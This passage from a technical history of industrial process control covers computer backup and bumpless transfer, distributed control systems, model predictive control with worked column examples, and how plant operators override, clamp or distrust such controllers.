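Even a computer that met the target could disrupt a plant more than the old controllers did. Suppose each of 200 analogue controllers is also available 99.95% of the time. Over a year, each system loses about 876 loop-hours of control. The analogue failures are scattered, so an operator usually has one valve to adjust by hand while a technician replaces the controller. The computer's failures interrupt control of all 200 loops during the same four hours or so, and no shift has enough people to run 200 valves by hand. Kloch and Schoeffler warned that such a failure could shut down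 the entire process and leave the plant with a lot of off-quality product.

### Backup and bumpless transfer

When the computer failed, the first defence was to hold every output at its last valid value. Stepping motors did this without extra equipment, since a motor that receives no pulses stays where it is. Conventional pneumatic valves needed a device to store the signal. But flows would drift even with the valves held in position, so an operator or a backup system had to take over soon.

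Manual stations let operators position valves by hand, which was practical for a few loops at a time. For critical loops, many early systems also kept analogue controllers in reserve. Manufacturers modified electronic controllers to take over automatically if the computer failed to update its output within a specified time. Smith describes a related device, the watchdog timer, which the computer's programs must keep resetting. If a program gets stuck, the timer runs out and sounds an alarm.

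Switching control between a person, a computer and a backup controller could jolt the valve. Suppose an operator has moved the steam valve to 60% by hand and then switches the loop to the computer, with a steady error of 0.4. If the computer uses the full position formula and still has 50% stored as the starting position, it calculates 50 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 51%, and the valve abruptly closes by nine percentage points. The incremental rule calculates only a change from the current position. Because the error is steady, the first term is zero and the second is 0.2, so the valve moves to 60.2%.

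Engineers call a switch without such a jump "bumpless transfer". The full formula can also achieve it, but only if the computer first reads the valve's actual position. The incremental rule does not need this reading because m_R cancelled out of it. When control passes from the computer to a backup controller, the backup has to start from the computer's last output to avoid a jump. Without bumpless transfer, operators would have had good reason not to take a loop back from the computer during a disturbance, when another jolt would do the most harm.

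These protections cost more than the expected savings. Smith writes that in many plants the backup was a complete analogue system. Williams (1969), in *Interface Requirements, Transducers, and Computers for On-Line Systems*, called the result a "monster". The potential saving had been about $1,000 per loop, but with standby controllers and output stations, a digital loop cost about $250 more than the analogue loop it was meant to replace. For 200 loops, a saving of $200,000 became an extra cost of $50,000. Bennett observes that part of the pressure for analogue backup came from established instrument makers, who promoted it strongly because it preserved their market.

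Williams preferred to back up one computer with another. If each is available 99.95% of the time and they fail independently, both should be out of service at the same time for only about eight seconds a year. But their failures may not be independent, because a shared power supply or the same programming error in both computers could stop both.

By 1970, Smith had concluded that savings on analogue hardware could not justify DDC, and that the expense of a computer could be justified only by using it for things that analogue equipment could not do or could do only with difficulty. Most installations were still supervisory, with a few DDC loops where these were especially attractive.

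### Many small controllers

Dividing the loops among many small computers was a cheaper way to prevent one failure from stopping them all. Kloch and Schoeffler had suggested in 1964 that a large plant could use five or ten, but they meant machines that computed with jets of fluid. The microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip, made the approach practical.

Honeywell had been working on a digital controller for individual loops since 1969. McMahon (2005) says in *Three decades of DCS technology* that the problems of cost and reliability had seemed insurmountable. Intel announced the 8080 in early 1974, and a single chip was powerful enough to handle several loops. In 1975 Honeywell installed the first test versions of its TDC 2000 at sites that included Exxon's refinery in Sarnia, Ontario, and a copper smelter in Utah. Yokogawa (2025) says it announced its own system,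 CENTUM, in June 1975, and calls it the world's first distributed control system (DCS).

In a DCS, many small digital controllers each handle some of the loops, and a network connects them to shared operator screens. Suppose a plant with 200 loops has 25 controllers that run eight loops each. When one fails, the plant loses automatic control of only eight loops. If each controller is only as reliable as the old central computer, failures are 25 times as frequent. The operators are still better off, because they can manage eight valves by hand but not 200. Small identical controllers are also easier to replace or duplicate.

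*Smart devices and fieldbuses can let you return to the 1940s*, a later Control Global article, argued that the TDC 2000 "was anything but distributed" because signals from the whole plant still came to a central control room, where microcomputers processed them and sent commands back out. It also argued that plants had given up "single-loop integrity", meaning that a fault in one loop's equipment affects only that loop. Both points are fair. In the systems of 1975, a failed processor affected only a group of loops, which was a great improvement on DDC but still worse than having a separate controller for each loop.

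Customers accepted the compromise. McMahon recalls that market analysts in the late 1970s expected analogue control to decline, but nobody anticipated how fast or how completely it would. US manufacturers' shipments in the category he uses to follow the DCS market rose from $420 million in 1981 to more than $1 billion in 1989.

### From the wall to the screen

Before these systems, a control room was mostly instruments. Standard Oil of Ohio's refinery in Toledo had a curved panel 96 feet long. Each controller had a built-in faceplate with a pointer, and operators could glance along the row to see whether the pointers were centred, which meant the plant was running steadily. If one faceplate failed, the operator lost sight of only that loop.

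In 1970, when most plants did not yet have screens, Smith described how operators could use them. A cathode-ray tube could show a diagram of the whole process, and the operator could use a light pen to select a part to view more closely or a setpoint to change. Sensors in alarm could blink on the screen. Williams expected screens to replace most of the alarm devices, logging typewriters and display panels by allowing "management by exception", in which the equipment draws attention only to what is abnormal.

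CENTUM had screens from the start, and Control Global describes a typical console of the period as having three. Operators could call up any loop from a chair instead of walking along a panel, but they saw far fewer loops at once. To notice a problem, they now had to choose the right display or rely on an alarm, and a serious upset could produce more alarms than anyone could read.

Shared screens brought back the risk that a single failure could affect the whole plant. Ed Bullerdiek, who led a control group at Marathon Ashland Petroleum in Detroit, told Control Global that loops which keep operating are of little value "if you can't see what is going on because the network is down". He said most plants would shut down if they could not restore the view quickly. An operator who cannot see the plant has, in practice, lost the power to veto or to act, even if every controller is working. Suppliers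 therefore duplicated the network as well.

### A base for later software

According to GlobalSpec's *Process Control Computers*, separate analogue controllers gave excellent control, but engineers could not easily reconfigure them or connect them to other computers in the plant. Nearly every function required its own hardware. An engineer might want the steam on the example column to rise as soon as the feed increases, without waiting for the tray to cool. This is feedforward control, one of the techniques that Smith thought could justify DDC. Adding it to an analogue panel required more equipment and wiring. In a digital system, both measurements are already in memory, so the engineer only has to add a calculation.

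Digital loops also made supervisory software easier to connect. A computer supervising analogue controllers needed its own connections to the instruments, and often a motor to turn each setpoint dial. With digital loops, it could read the measurements they had already collected and send back each setpoint as a number. According to Smith, there was also a legal advantage, because Hughes Aircraft's patent on using a digital computer to set the target of an analogue controller apparently did not cover setpoints sent to a digital one.

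Suppliers began to combine direct digital control (DDC) with supervisory control and optimisation before the microprocessor arrived. Honeywell (1968) advertised a DDC package that could run all three at the same time. Hix (1970), in *Status of process control computers in the chemical industry*, reported that many new chemical plants already had a digital computer as an integral part of their design. After 1975, plants bought digital loops as ordinary control equipment, whether or not they planned to use more advanced software.

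The distributed control system (DCS) lowered the cost of every later transfer of control to software. In the 1960s, a computer had to repay the price of the machine, its connections to the plant and the engineering study. With a DCS in place, the measurements, the setpoints and the switch back to operator control already existed, so a new program had to repay only its own cost. When Control Global asked engineers whether they wanted to return to single-loop controllers, Michael LaRocca of the chemical company Solutia said he had once ardently supported the idea but had changed his mind because multi-loop controllers were cheap and flexible and made advanced control easier. He also liked being able to change a control strategy without rewiring.

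## Model predictive control

A plant with steady control loops and a computer that calculates profitable setpoints can still earn less than it should. Qin and Badgwell explain that the most profitable operating point of a process unit often lies where several limits meet, so a controller has to keep the plant close to those limits without crossing them. Single loops do this poorly because each one responds only to its own measurement and disturbs its neighbours. The supervisory equations of the 1960s gave the best settings for a plant at steady state, but they did not predict how the plant would behave on the way there, when a temperature or a level might pass its limit for half an hour.

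Before model predictive control (MPC), engineers added logic to single-loop controllers. Brian Ramaker worked on a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, for Shell in 1968. In Control Global's *2022 Control Process Automation Hall of Fame* (2022), he recalls that the best available arrangement was a set of these controllers with extra logic, which pushed the unit to the limits that a separate calculation had selected. "It was a bit of a strange implementation, but it worked," he said. MPC selects the limits and pushes the unit to them in a single program.

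### Feed, steam and two limits

Suppose the feed to the example column can now change as well as the steam. Let F be the change in feed and S the change in steam, both in tonnes per hour from present operation. With profit in units of $20 an hour, so that an extra tonne of steam costs one unit, the invented figures are:

profit = 5F − S

Two limits apply. A column floods when so much vapour rises that the liquid can no longer drain down through the trays, and both feed and steam bring flooding closer:

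2F + 3S ≤ 7

The product also stays pure enough only if the steam rises by at least half as much as the feed:

S ≥ 0.5F

Profit is highest where the column is at both limits. Putting S = 0.5F into the flooding limit gives 3.5F = 7, so F = 2, S = 1 and the profit is 9, or $180 an hour. The steam flow rises from 10 to 11 tonnes per hour.

Raising the feed or the steam alone is not profitable, because more feed makes the product impure and more steam adds cost. An operator who adjusts one setpoint at a time must therefore raise the steam first, then the feed, and stop both at the right values.

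This is a small linear programme, a calculation that maximises a weighted sum within straight-line limits. It has an optimum at a corner of the permitted region, which is why the limits matter so much. Qin and Badgwell point out that if noisy measurements keep shifting the limits, the corner moves and the targets jump about with it. Several products use a quadratic function instead, whose optimum need not lie at a corner.

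The same example shows how better control raises profit. If the flooding measure swings by 1 either side of its average, the average can be no higher than 6, and the profit is about 7.7. If better control cuts the swing to 0.25, the average can rise to 6.75 and the profit to about 8.7. Qin and Badgwell credit this argument to the French engineer Jacques Richalet and his colleagues, who stressed that steadier operation brings little benefit until someone moves the setpoint closer to the limit.

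### One cycle of the controller

Manipulated variables are those the controller may move, in this case the setpoints for feed and steam. Controlled variables are those it must keep on target or within limits, such as the tray temperature and the flooding measure. The controller also reads disturbance variables, such as the temperature of the feed, which it can measure but not move. In refineries the program typically runs about once a minute. Each cycle follows roughly the sequence in Badgwell and Qin (2002), in *Industrial Model Predictive Control*:

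1. Read all the variables and the status of each signal.
2. Compare the measurements with the last predictions, and correct the new predictions for the difference.
3. Work out which variables are available.
4. Calculate the steady-state targets, as in the example above.
5. Calculate a series of future moves that takes the plant towards the targets.
6. Send the first move to the control loops, discard the rest and start again at the next cycle.

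The predictions are calculated from a step response. During a plant test, an engineer raises the steam setpoint by one tonne per hour, holds it and records the tray temperature. Suppose the tray is 0.5 °C warmer after one minute, 1.2 °C after two, 1.7 °C after three and 2.0 °C after four, and then stays there. These four numbers are the model, although real models usually need 30 to 120 of them for each pair of variables.

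The controller assumes that a move twice as large has twice the effect, and that the effects of separate moves add up. The prediction is then:

ŷ_(k+j) = a_1·Δu_(k+j−1) + a_2·Δu_(k+j−2) + … + a_(N−1)·Δu_(k+j−N+1) + a_N·u_(k+j−N) + b_k

Here k is the present minute and ŷ_(k+j) is the predicted tray temperature j minutes ahead. The numbers a_1 to a_N are the step response, so N is 4 in this example. Δu is the change in the steam setpoint at a given minute, and u is the setpoint itself. Both u and ŷ are deviations from the steady state at which the calculation began. The a_N term covers all moves old enough to have had their full effect. The last term, b_k, is the correction from step 2, the current measured temperature minus the model's prediction for it. With several manipulated variables, the controller adds their contributions.

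To choose the moves, it minimises:

J = w·[(ŷ_(k+1) − r)² + … + (ŷ_(k+P) − r)²] + λ·[(Δu_k)² + … + (Δu_(k+M−1))²]

subject to limits at every future minute:

u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max, |Δu| ≤ Δu_max, y_min ≤ ŷ ≤ y_max

The target temperature is r. The controller predicts the temperature P minutes ahead (the prediction horizon) and calculates M moves (the control horizon). The weight w sets how much temperature errors count, and λ sets the penalty on changing the steam setpoint. The limits apply to the steam setpoint, its change in any one minute, and the temperature. Qin and Badgwell's general form adds two penalties, one for exceeding limits that allow some violation and one for manipulated variables that deviate from their steady-state targets.

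Suppose the tray is steady but 1 °C too cool. To keep the arithmetic short, let P = 4, M = 1, w = 1 and λ = 5. J is smallest when

Δu = (0.5 + 1.2 + 1.7 + 2.0) ÷ (0.5² + 1.2² + 1.7² + 2.0² + 5) = 5.4 ÷ 13.58 ≈ 0.40

so the steam setpoint rises by 0.40 tonnes per hour. Without the penalty on moves, it would rise by 0.63, which is more than the tray needs in the long run. If the engineers had limited changes to 0.3 per minute, it would rise by 0.3.

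A minute later the tray should be 0.2 °C warmer. If it is, the same calculation gives a second move of 0.10. The total is then 0.50, which at 2.0 °C per tonne removes the error. If the tray has warmed by only 0.1 °C, b_k is −0.1, every prediction drops by 0.1 °C, and the second move becomes 0.14. Repeating the calculation this way lets an imperfect model give good control.

The correction assumes that whatever caused the mismatch will stay constant. If colder feed is gradually cooling the column, the error will keep growing, and the controller will respond too slowly. F.G. Shinskey made this complaint in a 1994 textbook, which Rawlings quotes in *Model Predictive Control* (2013). Shinskey argued that the new method could beat a PID controller when a setpoint changed, but not when a disturbance entered upstream of the slowest part of the process.

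### From a refinery strike to thousands of plants

Two groups developed predictive control independently. In France, Richalet's group had a software package, IDCOM, by 1973, according to Skogestad (2025). *Model Predictive Heuristic Control* (Richalet, Rault and colleagues, 1978) described how IDCOM identified a plant's responses and computed inputs that would make the plant follow a desired path. Their applications included a refinery distillation column, a power-plant steam generator and a PVC plant. The column earned an extra $150,000 a year because it could produce more of the lighter product.

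At Shell, the idea came from Charles Cutler, an engineer and doctoral student. *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) reprints his research proposal of August 1969, which required a controller to move the plant according to profit, plan future moves, correct its own prediction errors and approach limits without exceeding them. Cutler called the method dynamic matrix control (DMC), after the table of step-response numbers that links moves to predictions.

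The first trial took place in 1973, during a strike at Shell's refinery near New Orleans. Cutler by then managed the catalytic cracking process, and he later wrote that he "did not have to ask anyone for permission". He remembered being locked in for three or four months and writing the program himself, while Ramaker remembered a six-week strike and said he had programmed the controller in a couple of days. Either way, the controller's inventor could authorise its trial while the operators whose decisions it would take over were on strike. Phister's procedure of the 1950s had at least required operators to test a computer's advice before the computer could act.

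Early DMC had no systematic way of handling limits. Rawlings notes that the version published in 1980 was an ordinary least-squares calculation, which can produce a move larger than a valve can make. Shell engineers first added an equation whenever a manipulated variable neared its limit. In 1983 they presented a version that recast the problem as a quadratic programme, in which the computer minimises a squared objective like J with every limit written in explicitly. Standard software could solve it reliably. According to Control Global's *Remembering digital pioneer Charles R. Cutler*, Shell had more than 200 DMC controllers by the time Cutler left in 1984 to sell the technology to other companies.

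In a survey that Qin and Badgwell began in mid-1999, vendors reported 4,542 applications of linear MPC and 93 based on nonlinear models, together more than twice the total of five years earlier. Refining accounted for 67% of the applications with a known industry. The count is rough because each vendor decided what to count as an application, which could cover a single variable or an entire plant. The largest, at an olefins plant, had 603 controlled variables and 283 manipulated or disturbance inputs. The survey also left out controllers that operating companies had built for themselves.

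Companies reported large gains. Rawlings cites 800 to 1,200 applications in ethylene production, worth $500 million to $800 million a year in 2007. Eastman Chemical reported $30 million to $50 million a year from 55 to 60 applications, and the industrial gas company Praxair reported $16 million from more than 150. Eastman's figures come to at least $500,000 per application and Praxair's to about $100,000, so the benefit depends heavily on the plant.

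Such estimates need a baseline, but Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that after a few years the plant has often changed too much for a comparison with its performance before MPC. They also cite a survey of economic assessments that criticised the industry for relying on oversimplified assumptions. The spread of MPC is better evidence that companies found it worthwhile than any single dollar figure.

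Forbes and colleagues wrote in 2015 that industry had come to expect MPC in many applications. Skogestad and Adams say that most of the world's larger refineries still make extensive use of the original DMC formulation. Control Global's *Across an ocean and to the frontier of control theory* (2026) describes MPC as "foundational in modern process automation", with uses that extend to robotics and aerospace.

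### What the software decides and what people keep

MPC takes over the continual choice of setpoints for the valve loops, which operators or simpler control schemes had made before.

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Valve positions | Individual control loops |
| Setpoints of those loops, every minute or so | Predictive controller |
| Upper and lower limits | Operators and engineers |
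| Which variables the controller may use | Operators, or the software when a signal or loop fails |
| Model, prices, weights and ranking of limits | Engineers |
| Whether the controller runs | Operators, or the software after certain faults |

Model predictive controllers make too many decisions for operators to approve each one. In 2010 Cutler described a new controller for a Saudi ammonia plant. It had 41 manipulated variables and ran every 10 seconds, so it could change up to 246 setpoints a minute, or about 118,000 in an eight-hour shift.

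Operators therefore exercise most of their authority through limits. On an ordinary loop, a limit on the setpoint has no effect until someone tries to exceed it. In MPC, the best operating point usually lies on the limits, so changing one of those limits moves the plant to a new operating point. If an operator wants a safety margin and lowers the column's flooding limit from 7 to 6.3, the controller itself changes the two setpoints to F = 1.8 and S = 0.9, and the profit falls from 9 to 8.1.

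Operators thus delegate by setting limits. They state what the plant must not do, and the software chooses among the remaining possibilities according to the engineers' prices and weights. A badly chosen limit can do as much damage as a badly chosen setpoint. If the limit is too loose, the controller will drive the plant into conditions the operator never meant to allow, and if it is too tight, the plant loses money on every cycle.

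Operators can also remove a variable from the controller. Suppose the column's operator takes over the steam and leaves it at 10 tonnes per hour. S is now fixed at zero, so the feed cannot rise without breaking the purity limit, and the whole gain of 9 is lost. From then on, the controller treats the steam as a disturbance, measuring it and allowing for its effects. Setting a variable's upper and lower limits almost equal has much the same result, although the controller still appears to control the variable.

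These interactions can make correct behaviour look wrong. Forbes and colleagues give an example from a paper machine, where the steam pressures in two dryer sections control the paper's moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target. With two separate loops, the first moisture returns to its setpoint, but the second steam pressure reaches its limit and the second moisture stays off target. The predictive controller lets the first moisture fall below its setpoint so that the second can get closer to its own. This can look like an overreaction to someone used to single loops.

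Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators the predicted values and the limits that are holding a variable off target. Without that information, operators can still veto the controller but have little basis for judging when to do so. This judgment is harder with a larger controller. A single controller for the whole plant can account for every interaction, but its strange behavior has more possible causes, and switching it off affects the whole plant. With several smaller controllers, operators can stop one and leave the others running, though some coordination is lost. At the time of Qin and Badgwell's survey, Aspen Technology preferred one large controller where possible, while other vendors divided the plant among several.

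### Lost signals and conflicting limits

A predictive controller often has to keep working when a valve reaches the end of its travel or an analyser stops. Qin and Badgwell describe how the controller works out at every cycle which variables it can still use. If a loop below it is at its limit, the controller can move the loop's setpoint in only one direction. If the loop is out of service, the controller treats its setpoint as a disturbance.

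The response to a lost measurement depends on whether engineers have marked it as critical. In the two leading products of the time, from Aspen Technology and Honeywell, the controller switched off immediately if it lost a critical controlled variable. The loops below could then continue in automatic, as they did when a supervisory computer stopped. If a less important measurement failed, the controller used the model's prediction instead. This works for a while, but nothing corrects the prediction if it drifts from the actual value, so Honeywell's controller stopped controlling the variable after a set time.

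An instrument that gives a plausible but wrong reading is more dangerous than one that fails completely. Qin and Badgwell found that most products recognised only complete failures, in which the reading went outside set limits. If the column's tray thermometer starts to read 1 °C low, the controller will add about half a tonne of steam per hour to correct an error that does not exist, and the tray will end up 1 °C too hot.

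Losing one signal can also make the remaining control problem much harder. In a simulation of a catalytic cracking unit, the loss of an oxygen analyser left a controller with two temperatures that responded almost identically to every variable it could adjust. Controlling them separately would have required huge opposing adjustments that had little effect. A checking routine detected this and kept only the temperature that engineers had given the higher priority. When the researchers turned the routine off, the controller made erratic adjustments.

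Limits can conflict even when every signal works. Suppose a full tank upstream forces the column's feed to stay at least 2 tonnes per hour above its old level, and a change in pressure has cut the flooding limit from 7 to 5. At F = 2, purity requires S to be at least 1, but the flooding limit requires 4 + 3S ≤ 5, so S can be at most 0.33 and no steam setting satisfies both.

One solution is to make both limits soft, so that the controller may violate them but incurs a squared penalty for doing so. With equal weights, it sets S to 0.4, which leaves the column 0.2 over the flooding limit and 0.6 tonnes short of the steam it needs for purity. Engineers objected to this kind of compromise because some limits matter far more than others.

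By the late 1980s, products such as IDCOM-M, a successor to IDCOM, let engineers rank the limits. The controller satisfies the highest-ranked limits first and gives up lower ones if necessary. If flooding ranks above purity, it sets S at 0.33, which prevents flooding but leaves the product impure. If purity ranks higher, it sets S at 1, and the column exceeds its flooding limit by 2. The software applies the ranking in seconds, but engineers chose it when they set up the controller, perhaps years earlier. They thus took over part of the judgement that operators had exercised in a crisis.

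All the products in the survey treated the limits on manipulated variables as hard, meaning the controller never exceeds them. It can always obey these limits because it sets the variables itself. Hard limits on controlled variables are riskier because a large disturbance can make them impossible to meet, and enforcing them can make some processes unstable.

In some cases the controller switches itself off. Aspen Technology's DMC-plus did this, with a warning, if it could not find a way to stop a tank level from rising or falling indefinitely. It also switched off if its planned moves would end too far from the steady-state targets. This keeps the software from acting on a plan that does not work, but the likely cause is a large disturbance, so the operator may get the setpoints back just when the plant is hardest to run.

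### Evidence before closing the loop

The procedure Qin and Badgwell describe for handing setpoints to MPC came from vendors' manuals rather than an outside standard. Engineers first choose the variables. In a preliminary test, they move each manipulated variable, repair or retune the loops beneath it, and measure how long the plant takes to settle.

The main test can run day and night for 5 to 15 days. Engineers step each manipulated variable 8 to 15 times, making each move large enough that the response is at least six times the noise. Most packages test only one or a few variables at a time. If 20 variables are tested one at a time with 10 steps each, and the plant takes an hour to settle after each step, the test lasts 200 hours, or just over eight days. Operators may intervene to prevent a critical situation, but they must not coordinate their moves, because the software could then not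 separate the effects of different variables.

Identification software calculates the model from these data. The engineers configure the controller and connect it to a simulated plant, which responds to its moves and feeds the results back. They check how each controlled variable responds and what happens when the plant violates its main limits. They then change the simulated plant so that it no longer matches the controller's model, to find out how much model error the controller can tolerate.

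Qin and Badgwell warn that even the most thorough simulation "usually cannot exhaust all possible scenarios". The arithmetic supports them. In a controller with 20 variables, each of which may be in service or not, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, combinations, even before anyone considers which limits are active. Testing one combination a minute would take about two years. (Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a later development, usually depend on simulation for their training as well.)

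Next, the engineers install the controller on the live plant with the loop open. It reads the measurements and makes predictions but does not send its moves to the plant. The engineers compare the predictions with what the plant does. Finally, they close the loop and adjust the tuning as needed.

The open-loop stage resembles Phister's trial period, except that Phister's operators acted on the computer's printed guides and so tested its choices as well as its model. Comparing predictions with measurements tests only the model, and only for the moves that operators happen to make. Like the earlier supervisory equations, the model is least reliable under the conditions that operators used to avoid, and the controller will later push the plant towards those conditions. Forbes and colleagues write that the tests giving the best data are also likely to push the plant beyond its current operating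 limits.

There was also no agreed standard for when a model was good enough. Qin and Badgwell found no adequate way to judge this before the loop was closed, or to detect afterwards that a model had deteriorated. Practitioners dealt with the uncertainty by testing plants for longer than necessary and making controllers less aggressive.

Models become less accurate as equipment wears and feedstocks change, so the test data from commissioning eventually go out of date. Newer software can repeat the plant test while the controller is running, by adding small steps to the controller's moves and trying to keep the plant within its limits. At a Saudi Aramco refinery, such a test moved seven inputs at once and took about four days, much less time than the original test. The software can then estimate new models and load them into the running controller. Forbes and colleagues still want an engineer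 to examine the important models before the software loads them, and to understand what changed in the process. They see little need for faster, fully automatic updating because most chemical processes change slowly.

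## How operators override automation, and what happens to their skill

Operators can take back almost every decision that model predictive control (MPC) makes for them. The most visible way is to switch the controller off, but they can also put a single loop in manual or remove one variable from the controller. The least visible way is to narrow the limits until the software can change almost nothing. Howard Boder, a consultant who installs advanced controllers, writes in *Switching off* that operators on most sites have the final say over whether these controllers run.

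Desborough and Miller write in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* that operators make hundreds of these interventions in a shift, and that one can easily lead to another. In their example, two operators each act sensibly on what they know. The night operator retunes a loop to get the most throughput while cooling water is plentiful. The day operator, who is trying to save energy and hasn't been told about the change, gets a string of alarms from the same loop and puts it in manual. This wastes some energy and means adjusting the loop by hand for the rest of the shift.

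### Limits that leave nothing to decide

One refinery asked Boder to examine an optimiser that operators had left switched off for quite a while. It coordinated several predictive controllers on a catalytic cracking unit, from the reactor to the distillation columns downstream. Boder found that operators had gradually tightened, or "clamped", most of the limits on the flows, temperatures and pressures that the controllers could adjust, and many of the limits on the variables they were meant to control. Nearly all the controllers were stuck at a limit, so the optimiser had no room to make changes, and switching it back on would have achieved very little. Boder calls this the most common problem with multivariable controllers, and has seen it in petrochemical plants as well as refineries.

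The example column shows how much one clamp can cost. Its best settings were a feed change F of 2 and a steam change S of 1, for a profit (5F − S, in units of $20 an hour) of 9. Suppose an operator who dislikes large steam changes caps S at 0.4. Purity requires S to be at least half of F, so the feed can now rise by at most 0.8, and the profit is

5 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 3.6

or $72 an hour instead of $180. The flooding measure is now only 2.8, far below its limit of 7.

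A month later, after some trouble downstream, an operator on another shift caps the feed change at 0.3. The controller then sets S at 0.15, and the profit falls to 1.35, or $27 an hour. The steam cap no longer has any effect, so an engineer who removes it will see no improvement. In a controller with dozens of variables, clamps can pile up for years.

The column's service factor, the share of time that its controller is switched on, stays at 100% even when operators tighten the controller's limits. Real use is harder to measure. Counting the variables at their limits doesn't reveal it, because a predictive controller also holds variables at limits when it is running the column at full profit. The measure has to distinguish limits set by the equipment and the product from those set by an operator's caution. That caution may be justified. For example, an operator may cap the steam because the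 valve sticks above a certain opening.

A controller can also run out of room to adjust the process without any clamping. Desborough and Miller report that in 1998, at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, an oscillating reactor temperature often left a predictive controller fully constrained. The program above it, which was supposed to maximise the feed, could not run safely. A consultant traced part of the trouble to four badly tuned PID loops. Throughput rose after engineers corrected the tuning, updated a few models and revised the temperature limits.

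### Usage figures and where they come from

The best-known figures for how much plants use advanced control are more than 20 years old. *Best practices improve control system performance*, a 2006 *Oil & Gas Journal* article by David Shook of the software supplier Matrikon, reports that uptime averaged 86% in a Shell survey and 77% in a study of ethylene plants by Solomon, a benchmarking firm. Shook credits both figures to a 2002 article by den Bakker, Seppala and Snoeren in *Petroleum Technology Quarterly*. The figures are service factors, and by that measure the column above would be fully in use.

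Desborough and Miller, who worked for Honeywell, gave a bleaker estimate at about the same time. They estimated that up to 30% of predictive controllers were inoperative, and thought that operators had clamped a similar number until they were effectively inoperative too. If both shares were 30%, a survey would show 70% uptime even though only 40% of the controllers were doing useful work. Honeywell had an interest in showing that controllers needed better monitoring, and the paper does not explain how anyone counted the clamped ones.

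In a sample of 26,000 PID controllers, 36% were in open loop, meaning that they were in manual or their output was stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the record. This was normal for some loops, such as those controlling a bypass flow used only at start-up. Many of the loops in manual were obsolete or could not be closed because of an operating problem. The 36% therefore does not measure how many loops operators distrusted.

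A third claim is that about 65% of advanced control projects are off by the third year if nobody maintains their models regularly. Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020) makes it and cites three sources: Shook's article, a 2008 report by the consultancy ARC Advisory Group, and a private communication from 2018. Shook's article contains no such figure, but it does describe four paths that controllers take:

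| Share of applications | What happens | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Fail within months | Not stated |
| 40% | Fail within about three years | Inadequate, no monitoring |
| 25% | Keep delivering, but less | Good, no monitoring |
| 10% | Deliver more over time | Adequate, with online monitoring |

The first two rows add up to 65%, which is probably where the number comes from. If so, its meaning has changed. Shook's percentages cover all applications, including the well-supported ones, and a quarter of the total fail in the first months rather than in the second and third years. Shook gives no source for the four percentages, and Matrikon sold monitoring software.

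The 65% is also hard to reconcile with an average uptime of 86%, unless surveys of uptime leave out the controllers that plants have abandoned. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in which 33% of MPC users in Japan called dealing with deteriorating performance a major problem. That survey is newer, but it measures concern rather than use. Forbes and colleagues also noted in 2015 that the industry still had no standard way to monitor these controllers, which helps explain why good figures are scarce. The evidence shows that clamping and switching off were common around 2000, but it does not give a reliable rate for then or for now.

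### Who may change the limits

Boder describes two policies for what operators may change. Under the first, which most plants use, operators may change the limits on any variable and remove or restore any variable that is not critical. Under the second, which few sites have adopted, engineers lock some of the limits, and operators may only switch the controller on or off and change the few limits they need to run the unit.

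The argument for letting operators change the controller's limits is that good operators use this freedom well. They notice which limits are active, consider whether those limits are right, and find better ways to run the unit. Locking the limits discourages this. It also means that an operator with a sound objection to the controller moving one variable may have to stop it from moving all of them.

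The case for locking is that operators cannot quietly disable the controller, and if they switch it off, engineers have to deal with the cause. On the column, the steam cap costs $108 an hour, while switching the controller off costs the full $180 an hour. Switching off is cheaper if it gets the problem fixed in less than 60% of the time the cap would have lasted. For example, a cap that nobody notices for 30 days loses about $78,000, whereas a controller that is off for three days while an engineer repairs the model loses about $13,000.

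This favours locking only where an engineer will actually come. Shook's article describes plants where one engineer looks after several controllers along with other duties, and where diagnosing a large controller takes days or weeks. With so little support, operators would probably leave a locked controller off, and the plant would lose the $72 an hour it could have kept with a clamp.

### Why operators take over

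Operators sometimes override the software to correct it. Boder's list of causes includes a controller that lacks a limit operators care about, a model that no longer matches the process, and an optimisation that pushes towards the wrong limits. Other overrides have more to do with the operators themselves. An outside operator covering the control panel may never have been trained to use the controller, and some operators prefer to run the unit themselves. When one part of a large controller misbehaves, operators tend to switch off all of it instead of isolating the fault.

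Forbes and colleagues describe two ways operators can respond badly when problems persist with a new controller. They may switch it off whenever its actions are hard to understand, sometimes for the rest of the shift. Or they may hand over all responsibility to it and then blame it for everything that goes wrong in the process. Either response can occur even with a controller that works well if operators do not understand it.

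*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research from many fields, defines disuse as rejecting automation that would have helped, and misuse as relying on it where it is unreliable. An operator who never trusts the column's controller gives up $180 an hour, while one who trusts it completely will miss a faulty thermometer. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. The aim is for trust to match what the automation can do.

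### The pasteurisation experiments

Psychologists studied these choices in the laboratory with a simulated plant that pasteurises milk. Milk flows from a vat through a pump and a heater to a three-way valve. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the start. The participant sets the steam by hand, and can type in a rate for the pump or leave it on automatic. The score is the share of milk that the participant pasteurises successfully.

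Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, gave a pump in a simulated plant various faults and asked participants to rate their trust in it. Participants used the automation when they trusted it and took over by hand when they did not. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced it, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to separate components. A harmless but visible fault in a controller may therefore be worth fixing.

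In his 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which Moray supervised, John Lee also considered participants' confidence in their own manual control. Over four experiments, he tracked how trust and self-confidence changed from trial to trial and how people divided the work between themselves and three automatic controllers. A fault affected trust for several trials. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. Later research also suggests that people are more likely to use automation when they trust it and have little confidence in themselves.

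This finding is a problem for plants because self-confidence is different from skill. A confident operator may take over from a controller that is doing better than any person could, while an operator who has lost confidence through lack of practice may leave a failing controller on.

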